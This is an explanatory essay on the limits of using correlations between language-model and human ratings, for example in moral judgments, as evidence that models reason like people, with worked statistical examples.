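# Why Numerical Ratings Alone Cannot Show That Language Models Reason Like Humans

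## How studies compare model and human ratings

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have given these models many questionnaires meant for people, on subjects ranging from how familiar words are to how wrong lying is. Usually, people and a model rate the same items on a numerical scale, and the researcher computes how closely the two sets of ratings agree. Close agreement alone does not show that the model reasons about the items as people do.

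The ratings are typically Likert-style, meaning that each answer is a point on an ordered numerical scale, for instance from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021) point out in *Capturing richer information* that, strictly, a "Likert scale" is the combined score from several such questions, and a single answer is only a Likert-type response. Some studies instead use a slider, on which respondents can mark any point along a line, often from 0 to 100. Sliders give results much like those of the numbered format, although they look more precise.

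### A typical rating study

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) is a practical guide to studies that compare model and human ratings in psycholinguistics. Psycholinguists need to know how concrete, familiar or emotional thousands of words seem to ordinary readers, because these qualities affect how people process language.

Suppose the quality is concreteness. The researcher chooses words that cover the whole range from very abstract, such as "hope", to very concrete, such as "blackbird". A group of people then rates every word from 1 to 5. Ten to twenty raters are usually enough, and Conde and colleagues advise starting with twelve and checking how consistent their ratings are with one another. If consistency is poor, one or two people may have answered carelessly, or people may really disagree about the quality, in which case the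 study needs more raters. The researcher then averages each word's ratings and treats the average as the human answer.

To collect a model's concreteness ratings, Conde and colleagues recommend a prompt that gives the scale, the meanings of 1 and 5, three example words for each end and an instruction to answer with only a number. The researcher sends each word in a separate query, because earlier answers may affect later ones if the model receives the whole list at once. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the unit of text it works with, whereas a completed questionnaire contains one answer per word. The researcher can therefore either take the model's most probable number or compute a weighted average. If the model gives probability 0.1 to "3", 0.5 to "4" and 0.4 to "5", the weighted average is 4.3.

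Each word now has two numbers, one from people and one from the model, and the researcher needs a summary of how well they match. The standard choice is Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line. To compute it, take each rating's distance from the average of its own set, multiply the paired distances and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together:

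r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Suppose people give four items average ratings of 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and the model gives the same items 3, 2, 6 and 5. Both sets average 4. The human ratings differ from that average by −2, −1, 1 and 2, the model's differ by −1, −2, 2 and 1, and the products of these differences sum to 8. The squared differences in each set sum to 10, so r = 8/10 = .8. r measures only how closely the two sets of ratings fit a straight line. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have an exact straight-line relation although the numbers differ.

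When the answers are categories, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", researchers often use Cohen's kappa (κ) instead. Two raters who answer at random will still agree some of the time, and kappa removes that part:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left after removing chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative values mean less than that. Suppose a person and a model each call 70 of 100 actions wrong and give the same verdict on 80 of them. Two unrelated raters who each called 70% of actions wrong would both say "wrong" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "not wrong" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so chance alone yields 58% agreement. Kappa is then (0.80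 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about .52, well below the raw agreement of .80. On a seven-point scale, the basic form of kappa counts only exact matches, so a 4 against a 5 is as much a miss as a 1 against a 7. This is one reason studies of Likert-style ratings tend to report r.

The method has several advantages. Ratings are easy to collect. Conde and colleagues estimate that a person can give trustworthy ratings of about a thousand words an hour, and a model can rate many thousands without tiring. Ratings also keep distinctions that a yes-or-no question loses, since most people would call both lying and murder immoral but would not rate them equally. Results are easy to analyse and compare, because a correlation has the same range in a study of words as in a study of crimes. The method also doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own thinking, which is useful because people have limited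 access to the processes behind their judgments. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, regard models' explanations of themselves as very unreliable too.

Comparison with a reference answer dominates at least one neighbouring field, the evaluation of language models' moral competence. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 such evaluation papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked models for verdicts, in formats that ranged from right-or-wrong choices to Likert scales and free text. Fifty-two (75%) scored the verdicts against a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts, while 33 (48%) asked for a justification of any kind.

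### GPT-3.5 and 464 moral scenarios

In an influential paper from July 2023, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared people's moral judgments with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took their scenarios from five published papers that already contained human ratings. The scenarios included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car, and the scale ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The researchers showed the model 16 scenarios as examples and then had it rate the remaining 464. They also checked whether the model had memorised the scenarios.

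Dillion and colleagues found that the model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at r = .95. In the one dataset that allowed a breakdown, the correlation stayed above .93 for both genders and for every age group. Earlier work with an older model and a cruder distinction between immoral and not immoral had reached .79. A correlation of .95 means that a straight line through the model's ratings accounts for about 90% of the variation in the human averages (.95² ≈ .90). Few measures in psychology predict anything that well. Dillion and colleagues write that they were doubtful at the start.

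They then proposed fairly modest ways to use models as stand-ins for human participants. A researcher could try out dozens of half-formed hypotheses on a model, pilot new questionnaire items, or look for corroboration after collecting human data. They called the correlation "just one anecdote" and thought that models would probably never replace participants altogether. Their main reservation was that any one model can act as only a single participant, because models approximate the average judgment better than they capture the differences between people. They also reported that GPT-3.5, unlike people, did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and that it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

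Dillion and colleagues also offered a possible reason for the success. Moral judgments depend heavily on a few features of a scenario, such as whether someone acted intentionally, whether the act caused damage and whether there was a vulnerable victim, and a language model may detect these easily. This is a sensible hypothesis about how the model arrives at its ratings, but the correlation does not test it because it compares only the final ratings.

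An opinion article in The Canberra Times drew a larger conclusion from a study that found a correlation of over .93 between human and ChatGPT evaluations of hundreds of moral scenarios. The article called the two sets of evaluations "almost identical" and suggested using ChatGPT to aid moral reasoning, especially about public policy. But weighing the side effects of a policy is very different from matching people's ratings of dirty jokes and similar scenarios, and the correlation alone doesn't show that ChatGPT can do it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), among others, has since challenged even the narrower case for replacing human participants with language models.

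### Four claims behind one correlation

Part of the trouble is that "the model judges like people" can mean at least four things, and they need very different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts average human answers to items like those in the test. A high correlation is direct evidence for this claim, which is enough for some purposes. Someone who collects familiarity ratings to estimate how hard a text will be to read mainly needs the ratings to predict difficulty, and how the raters arrive at them matters less. Psycholinguists have long used human ratings this way, without knowing how the brain produces them.

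Researchers who hope to replace participants with a model also need it to give human-like answers to new items. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that model and human results match in one setting, then use the model alone in a related one. This inference depends on how closely the two settings resemble each other, and it is weaker still if the test items were in the model's training text but the new ones were not. Researchers rarely check directly whether the match extends to new items. The paper cites a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which compared a model's predictions with human ones on novel scenarios.

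Even accurate predictions on new items can mislead a researcher who wants to measure an effect. Suppose researchers want to know whether political affiliation changes how much people donate, and the model guesses slightly too high for one party and slightly too low for the other. Both guesses are nearly right, but the estimated difference between the parties is wrong. Hullman and colleagues report a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but still biased the estimate by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

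A further claim is that a model shares people's reasoning, meaning that it uses the same reasoning strategy as they do. A reasoning strategy is the information a judge uses and the rule for combining it. For example, one judge might score an act from 0 to 3 for the harm it did and from 0 to 3 for how deliberate it was, then rate its wrongness as 1 plus the two scores. This judge gives a serious accident, with harm 3 and intent 0, a 4. Another judge, who ignores intent and rates every act at 1 plus twice the harm, gives the same accident a 7. The two judges use different information and different rules. A model that used the same strategy as people would respond as they would if someone changed the harm or the intent.

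Knowing a model's strategy is most useful to developers who want to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Snoswell and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent, a system that acts in a person's place, must be able to reason about ethics on the spot unless its developers confine it so carefully that they can foresee every ethical consideration it might face and settle any conflicts beforehand. A developer who knows which considerations the agent weighs, and how, can work out what it is likely to do in a case that no test covered. The strategy doesn't have to be human for this, but if it is, the developer can use what psychologists already know about people, a benefit that Almeida and colleagues also see.

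People who take advice from a model that reproduces the average rating can learn roughly what most people would think of an act. But someone deciding about a parent's end-of-life care usually also wants advice that responds to the particular facts of the case, for reasons they can examine. If the model used the same strategy as people, that would be some assurance that its advice depends on the facts people care about. The advice could still be bad, since people often reason badly.

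The strongest claim is that models and people use the same internal process, carrying out a strategy through the same intermediate steps. Two systems can share a strategy without sharing those steps. A shopkeeper and a pocket calculator both add up the prices on a bill, but the shopkeeper carries digits in base ten and the calculator switches circuits in binary. Almeida and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's physical workings from the "abstract logic" that links its inputs to its outputs. They note that brains and computer chips plainly differ in hardware but might still share roughly the same logic. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* separates functional equivalence, which concerns outputs, from mechanistic equivalence, which concerns processes, and lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" as a fallacy.

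People who use language models to replace study participants or to get advice rarely need the models to reason by the same processes as humans. Cognitive scientists who want to treat a language model as a working model of the mind do need this, and some of them have begun to look for evidence beyond ratings. Hullman and colleagues describe one attempt, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on data from psychology experiments and then tested how well its internal activity predicted the brain activity of people in a scanner.

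## Why equal ratings do not show equal reasoning

Many different strategies can lead to the same rating. Suppose a judge scores an act from 0 to 5 for harm and from 0 to 5 for intent, averages the two scores and adds 1. An act with harm 5 and intent 1 gets a 4, and so does an act with harm 1 and intent 5, or one with 3 for both. Someone who sees only the 4 can't recover the two scores or the rule that combined them. More ratings help only if the rules that might have produced them give different answers for some of the items.

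### Two judges in perfect agreement

Suppose Judge A rates the wrongness of an act as 1 plus its harm score, and Judge B rates it as 1 plus its intent score. A researcher gives both judges six acts, from a harmless slip to a planned killing, that score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on both harm and intent. Both judges answer 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, so their ratings correlate perfectly (r = 1). Yet A would give the same ratings if every act had been an accident, and B would give the same ratings if nobody had been hurt.

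The researcher adds two more acts. In one, a driver's brakes fail without warning and a pedestrian dies (harm 5, intent 0). In the other, someone poisons a colleague's coffee, but the cup tips over before the colleague drinks (harm 0, intent 5).

| Strategy | Six matched acts | Accident | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: harm alone | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Judge B: intent alone | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 6 |
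| Average of harm and intent | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Whichever score is larger | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each judge's eight ratings still average 3.5. On the six matched acts, the products of the two judges' distances from that average sum to 17.5, and so do each judge's squared distances, so r = 1. Each new act is 2.5 above the average for one judge and 2.5 below it for the other, so it subtracts 6.25 from the sum of products and adds 6.25 to each sum of squares. With both new acts included, the products sum to 5 and each judge's squares sum to 30. The correlation therefore falls from 1 to 5/30, or about .17, although neither judge has changed strategy.

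The bottom two rows of the table show that A and B aren't the only strategies that fit the ratings. Any weighted average of harm and intent gives the matched acts the ratings 1 through 6, so infinitely many strategies would produce those six ratings.

Even a careful researcher can end up with items like the first six. The acts people consider worst tend to be both harmful and deliberate, and those they consider trivial tend to be neither, so collecting acts from across the whole scale can easily produce a set in which the two features go together.

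### What agreement implies

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how scientists draw conclusions about human minds and brains from artificial neural networks, which include language models. Applied to ratings, the pattern of argument they found is this: if a model reasons as people do, its ratings will agree with theirs; the ratings agree; therefore, the model reasons as people do.

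Inferring that a model reasons like a person because its ratings match is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. If it rained overnight, the lawn is wet, but a wet lawn doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have left a sprinkler on. Guest and Martin compare two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and keep the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. You can't learn how the clockwork one works by opening the digital one.

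They also noticed that researchers count successes as evidence that a network works like the brain, but seldom count failures as evidence against it. When a network's output correlates with human data, many conclude that it works like the brain. The same networks can mistake a photograph of a panda for a gibbon after someone alters the pixels in ways people can't see. Researchers then tend to conclude that the network needs different training or a different design. They seldom conclude that the original claim of likeness was wrong, so they aren't really testing it.

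Scientists rarely claim to prove anything by deduction, though, and a wet lawn is some evidence of rain. Many would say only that agreement makes shared reasoning more likely. How much more likely depends on a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement, if the reasoning is shared) / P(agreement, if it is not)

A researcher's odds on shared reasoning after the study should equal their odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a researcher starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. On the six matched acts, every strategy in the table agrees perfectly with every other, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. The researcher should stay at 20% despite the perfect correlation. Now suppose that, on a better set of items, a model with people's strategy would reach the observed agreement 95% of the time and a model with some other strategy would reach it 5% of the time. The ratio is 19,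 so the odds become 4.75 to 1 and the probability rises to about 83%.

Researchers cannot tell from the correlation alone how probable it would be if the model reasoned like humans, or how probable it would be if the model did not. The second probability is harder to estimate, because researchers must think of other ways the model might have produced its ratings and work out what ratings each would give. For instance, the model may have learned which words tend to appear near condemnation in its training text. If that would also produce a correlation of r = .95 on the chosen items, the correlation is no reason to prefer shared reasoning as the explanation.

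Psychologists had this problem with their own theories before language models existed. Guest and Martin cite Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler, who argued in 2000 that a good fit between a theory and data is weak evidence by itself. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether they were ever likely to occur. If a theory could fit any plausible result, fitting the observed one does not support it. Likewise, matching the human averages does not show that a model reasons like people if almost any sensible way of rating the items would have matched them too.

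### Same answers, different computations

The accident and the failed attempt reveal differences between judges who agree on other items. But two systems can agree on every item and still work differently.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) puts this distinction at the centre of a long dispute over theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. Some researchers ask whether a model's answers match people's, while others ask whether the model computes its answers as people do. The paper compares this with asking whether a model has learned to multiply. A stored table of answers is enough if the question is only whether the model gives the right products, but not if the question is whether it has learned the procedure that people use. However, people sometimes rely on memorised tables too.

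They also imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether it touches its forehead when it sees its reflection. The engineer builds a robot whose only instruction is to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot passes, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself. We can still learn something from the test about children, who presumably aren't following that instruction.

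Hu and colleagues think the difference between matching people's answers and matching their reasoning explains much of the disagreement about language models. In one well-known study, GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Other researchers found that models failed such tasks after small changes that people would hardly notice. Both sets of findings can be true, because the favourable studies mostly compared answers, while the unfavourable ones were mostly designed to find out how the models reached them.

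Cognitive scientists have long called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also carry out the same program, step by step, even on different hardware. Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* treats the idea that the mind computes as a literal hypothesis. Pylyshyn needed the stronger standard to test it, because the test depends on being able to tell when a program and a person are doing the same computation.

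A high correlation between ratings on a few hundred items does not show even weak equivalence, which requires the same output for every possible input. Shared reasoning requires more than matching ratings on those items, but it does not require strong equivalence, because the intermediate steps can differ.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even complete weak equivalence would leave open whether a system is intelligent. He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. Block imagined a team of programmers who write down every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible, then store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the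 next line. After each reply from the person, the machine narrows the list to the conversations that still match and picks again. It can hold a sensible conversation about anything, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list would be impossibly long. This doesn't weaken his argument, which is about what the word "intelligent" means, because a counterexample to a definition only has to be possible in principle. But the equivalent machine for a rating study is easy to build, since it only needs to store 464 numbers to match people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios.

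Block thought that a being could be intelligent without working as humans do. If we met Martians who traded with us and made films we enjoyed, and then found that their psychology worked on quite different principles, he argued, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. So evidence that a model reasons differently from people is not, by itself, evidence that it doesn't reason.

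Language models have reached right answers by strange methods. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu et al., 2025) cites research on very small language models trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The models used trigonometric identities and Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. People don't add hours this way, and comparing correct answers would not have revealed the difference.

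### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 Nature article, Haas and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, applied a version of this argument to the evaluation of moral judgment. They distinguish moral performance, or producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing those outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site.

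Tests that check only whether outputs are acceptable have what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes it as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. The risk is especially serious for language models because their training text contains so much moral discussion, including the standard test questions and commentary on the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that the models can't have seen, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

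Haas and colleagues also want evaluators to vary each question. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it is part of planning a surprise party. A competent judge should respond to that difference but not to whether the deception took place on a Monday or a Tuesday. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply.

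Haas and colleagues' distinction resembles the one between matching ratings and shared reasoning, but moral competence is a standard for good judgment, while shared reasoning is a likeness to people. A model could have one without the other. If people let a defendant's looks affect their verdicts, a model that did the same would share their reasoning and be less competent for it. A model could also respond to all the right considerations but weigh them as few people would. Their argument is still relevant to rating studies because judging either competence or likeness requires knowing which features of a case the model's answer depends on, and agreement on a fixed set of cases doesn't show that.

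May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. The facsimile problem shows that good answers are compatible with imitation, but they are also compatible with competence, so the problem alone can't establish that current systems lack it.

### Can enough agreement settle the matter?

This may seem too strict. Matching people on a few convenient items proves little, but one could argue that a model that matched them across thousands of new and varied cases must be doing something like what they do. The idea is old. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Descartes accepted that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular prompts, but took the ability to respond suitably in endlessly varied circumstances as a sign of reason.

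Testing more varied acts does help. Suppose the researcher tests every combination of harm and intent from 0 to 5, which makes 36 acts. Harm and intent are then unrelated across the set, so the correlation between judge A and judge B falls to 0. If people weigh harm and intent equally, each judge's ratings correlate with theirs at only .71. If the model's ratings correlated with people's at .95, the researcher could rule out both A and B as descriptions of the model.

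A judge who gives harm twice the weight of intent would correlate at .95 (3/√10) with people who weigh the two equally, the same figure Dillion and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. The scenarios in that study did not form a neat grid like this one, so the match is only an illustration, but it shows that a very high correlation can leave room for disagreement about particular cases. People who weigh harm and intent equally rate the fatal accident and the spilt poison as equally bad, at 3.5 each, while the judge who favours harm rates the accident as worse, at 4.3 against 2.7. Real moral cases vary in far more than two respects, so no study can cover every combination. Agreement across more varied cases rules out more strategies, because different strategies would give some of those cases different ratings.

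Libert and colleagues go further and argue that evaluators can measure moral competence from behaviour alone. They say a model's verdict should stay the same when only the wording of a situation changes, and should not switch back and forth as the stakes steadily rise. None of the nine leading models they tested met their conditions in all three simulated jobs, and in one comparison rewording alone shifted how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points. This is a good reply to the claim that behaviour can tell us nothing about reasoning. It gives less support to treating rating agreement as evidence of human-like reasoning, because their evidence comes from how a model's behaviour changes between versions of a situation. They don't compare the models with people, and a model could meet their conditions with coherent judgments that few humans would share.

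A more practical reply is that a model may not need to work the way people do to predict their responses. Anthis and colleagues defend using language models to simulate participants in social research, and there is evidence to support them. In 70 experiments on representative American samples, GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in effect sizes. In another project, researchers gave a model long interviews with 1,052 people and had it predict each person's survey answers. Its predictions were 85% as accurate as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier. Someone piloting a questionnaire can use such predictions without knowing how the model produces them. Anthis and colleagues think that some fields, such as macroeconomics, may need little detail about individual minds, although cognitive psychology needs a great deal.

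This reply works for the modest claim that a model predicts average answers to familiar kinds of question, but it is weaker for new kinds, as Centaur shows. Researchers made Centaur by further training an open language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models did. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), a letter mainly about thinking time, cites a later test of Centaur's digit span, the number of digits a person can hear and then repeat. Most adults manage about seven, while Centaur repeated 256 without a mistake.

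One absurd result doesn't cancel Centaur's successes elsewhere, but it shows the problem with not knowing why predictions succeed. If Centaur had shared people's limited short-term memory, a researcher could have expected it to fail at long strings, as people do. Without knowing whether a model shares such limits, the researcher has to check each new kind of task against human data, and much of the reason for using a model was to avoid that work. Anthis and colleagues list both "alienness", a superficial match produced by mechanisms unlike ours, and poor generalisation among the five challenges that simulations still have to overcome.

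Another objection is that we can't observe other people's reasoning directly either. We decide that they think, and roughly how, from what they say and do. Harnad (1991) observes in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that in practice we all use some form of the Turing Test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can be told apart from a person's. Refusing to judge a language model in the same way can look like prejudice.

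The same judgement can be stronger evidence of shared reasoning when it comes from a person than when it comes from a language model. We already know that other people have brains like ours and learned about harm and blame in much the way we did. So even before a stranger agrees with us that a theft was wrong, they probably share our reasoning, and few other explanations of the agreement are as good. A language model's training on human writing might have given it something like our strategies, but it might also have given it other ways to arrive at our answers. A model is therefore more likely than a stranger to agree with us without sharing our reasoning. We also watch people in many situations and ask them follow-up questions, which gives us far more evidence than a column of ratings.

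Some philosophers would object to looking for a hidden mechanism, but Judges A and B differ even by their standard. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language would have as much claim as a human to know it, even if its insides were entirely different. On this view, internal differences matter only if they affect what a system does or would do. Judges A and B behave identically on six acts, but they would behave very differently from each other if someone changed the intent behind those acts.

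Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. On their view, the belief that a driver meant to hit someone is whatever state arises from evidence of intent and, together with other beliefs, affects blame, anger and the wish to punish. Such a state could exist in a computer as well as in a brain. To credit a model with people's moral reasoning, a functionalist would need evidence that some state in the model plays that role, and a correlation between the model's final ratings and people's doesn't provide it.

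## What the rating scale and the correlation leave out

A correlation of .95 also leaves out much of the detail in the ratings. The rating scale, the averaging over people and the correlation formula each discard information. Depending on what is lost, a model can look more or less like people than it is.

### From a judgment to a number

Answers on a Likert-style scale are ordinal data, which means they are ordered but may not be equally far apart. Most people may see a large difference between "not wrong" and "slightly wrong" and a small one between "very wrong" and "extremely wrong", yet each difference counts as one point in an average or a Pearson correlation.

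The numbers assigned to the answers on a scale can change which of two acts is rated worse on average. Suppose two people rate acts as "not wrong", "slightly wrong", "moderately wrong", "very wrong" or "extremely wrong", numbered 1 to 5. Both give act A a 3, while one gives act B a 2 and the other gives it a 5. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But if people think of "moderately wrong" as much nearer to "extremely wrong" than to "slightly wrong", then 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 might be better numbers for the five answers. With those numbers, A averages 4 and B still averages 3.5, so A is now rated worse even though neither person has changed an answer.

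Spearman's rank correlation avoids the assumption of equal steps by using only the order of the items. An ordinal regression estimates the steps instead. It treats each answer as a sign of an underlying opinion that can have any strength, and it places cut points where people switch from one answer to the next:

P(answer ≤ k) = F(τₖ − μ)

Here μ is the typical strength of opinion about an item, τₖ is the cut point between answer k and the next one up, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, usually the cumulative normal or logistic curve. The cut points don't have to be evenly spaced. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) used a regression of this kind to test whether a short story changed language models' answers to questions such as whether a fake crowd is still a crowd.

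Judges also differ in how they use the ends of a scale. One person may save the 7 for atrocities, while another gives it to jumping a queue. Psychologists call such habits response styles, and they are hard to tell apart from real differences of opinion.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) studies sentences such as "Even Mike can bake a cake," which suggests that Mike is a poor baker, and "Only Mike can bake a cake," which suggests that he is a good one. In the study, 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rated the person's ability in 60 such sentences from 1 to 5. People gave the "even" sentences an average of 2.07 and the "only" sentences 4.31. The model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00, because it gave every "only" sentence the top mark every time. These ratings are consistent with the model drawing a stronger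 conclusion from "only" than people did, but also with it drawing the same conclusion and using the end of the scale more freely.

Brousse and Radpour also made some versions of the scale horizontal and others vertical, and in half of them they swapped the ends labelled high and low ability. None of these changes removed or reversed the difference between "even" and "only", for people or for the model, so the difference didn't come from a preference for one side of the scale. Swapping the labels can't rule out a preference for extremes, though, because a rater who favours both ends will still favour them after the swap.

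### Averaging over people

If half of a sample rates an act 1 and the other half rates it 7, the average is 4. A model that always answers 4 matches that average even though nobody in the sample gave that rating.

Real moral questions can divide people almost this sharply. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a study from January 2026, people rated how moral it would be to hand an employee over to smugglers to save the rest of the staff. On a scale from 1 to 7, 29.7% chose 1 and 33% chose 5, 6 or 7. ChatGPT answered 2 and Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, answered 3. The human answers average about 3.4, so Sonnet came fairly close to the mean, but only about one person in eight chose 3. The overall figures also combine two language groups that answered differently, with 40.3% of people choosing 1 in one group and 20.3% in the other.

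Averaging people's ratings can also suggest a strategy that nobody uses. If half the people in a population judge by harm alone, as Judge A did, and half by intent alone, as Judge B did, their mean rating for any act is 1 plus the average of its harm and intent scores. For the fatal brake failure, half answer 6 and half answer 1, so the mean is 3.5. A model that averages harm and intent for each act would match the human means perfectly, even on all 36 combinations of harm and intent, where Judges A and B are easy to tell apart. A researcher might conclude that people and the model both balance harm against intent, when only the model does.

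Averaging people's ratings also raises their correlation with a model's ratings. Suppose each person's rating of an item is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal part, and that the two vary equally and independently. A model that reproduces the shared part exactly will correlate with any one person's ratings at 1/√2, or .71. If the researcher averages the ratings of 20 people, most of the personal parts cancel and the correlation rises to 1/√(1 + 1/20), or .98, even though the model is no more like any of those people than before.

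In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, GPT-4 and a group of volunteers rated how positive or negative ambiguous words were in context, for instance "mean" in the sense of nasty and in the sense of average. The researchers then compared both with the average ratings from an earlier published study. GPT-4's rank correlation with those averages was .75, while the typical volunteer's was .55. GPT-4 matched the averages better than about 80% of the volunteers did, and it took the pooled ratings of 11 people to do better than the model. Agreement with the average doesn't measure how much a model reasons like a human. If it did, GPT-4 would reason more like a human than most humans do. An average combines many people's ratings, so it doesn't represent any one person's reasoning strategy.

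### What a correlation doesn't register

Two sets of ratings can have an r of 1 even if one is a shifted or stretched version of the other, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. On a scale with a meaningful middle, such as one from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), shifting or stretching the ratings can greatly change what they mean. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The table compares them with four possible sets of model ratings.

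| Model's ratings | r | Mean absolute gap | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stretched: −4, −2, 2, 4 | 1 | 1.5 | .80 |
| Shifted up: 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | .56 |
| Partly reordered: −1, −2, 2, 1 | .80 | 1 | .80 |

The shifted model rates the worst act neutral and the next worst slightly moral. People rate both acts as wrong, yet r is still 1. The reordered model's ratings are on the same side of neutral as people's for every act and are closer to them on average, but its r is the lowest of the four.

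The mean absolute gap is the average distance between the two ratings of each item, regardless of direction. The last column gives the concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989 to measure how closely pairs of numbers fall on the line where the two are equal:

ρc = 2sxy / [sx² + sy² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Here sxy is the covariance (the average product of the paired distances from each set's mean), sx² and sy² are the variances, and x̄ and ȳ are the means. For the stretched ratings, the covariance is 5, the variances are 2.5 and 10, and both means are 0, so the coefficient is 10/12.5, or .80. A difference between the two sets in mean or spread makes the denominator larger, so the coefficient is never further from zero than r. The coefficient can't distinguish between different faults, since the stretched and the reordered ratings both score .80.

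*ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, a paper in Scientific Reports by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, found something close to the stretched pattern. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the researchers had two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared the results with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

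The two models also gave only 9 and 16 different scores to the 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging explains part of this difference, since one person answering in whole numbers on a nine-point scale could give at most nine different scores. But the models still gave the same score to situations that people, on average, rated quite differently. The models' ratings would be useless for a study of moral judgment that depended on those differences, however high the correlation.

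With 940 raters, the human averages are precise enough that even small gaps are statistically detectable. Both models are also now old. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models against 727 Americans on 144 moral scenarios. Correlations ranged from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. The mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps, fell from 1.92 for GPT-3.5 to 1.00 for GPT-5, but it was lowest, at 0.57, for Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model. A researcher choosing a model by correlation would therefore pick GPT-5, even though Qwen had the lower error.

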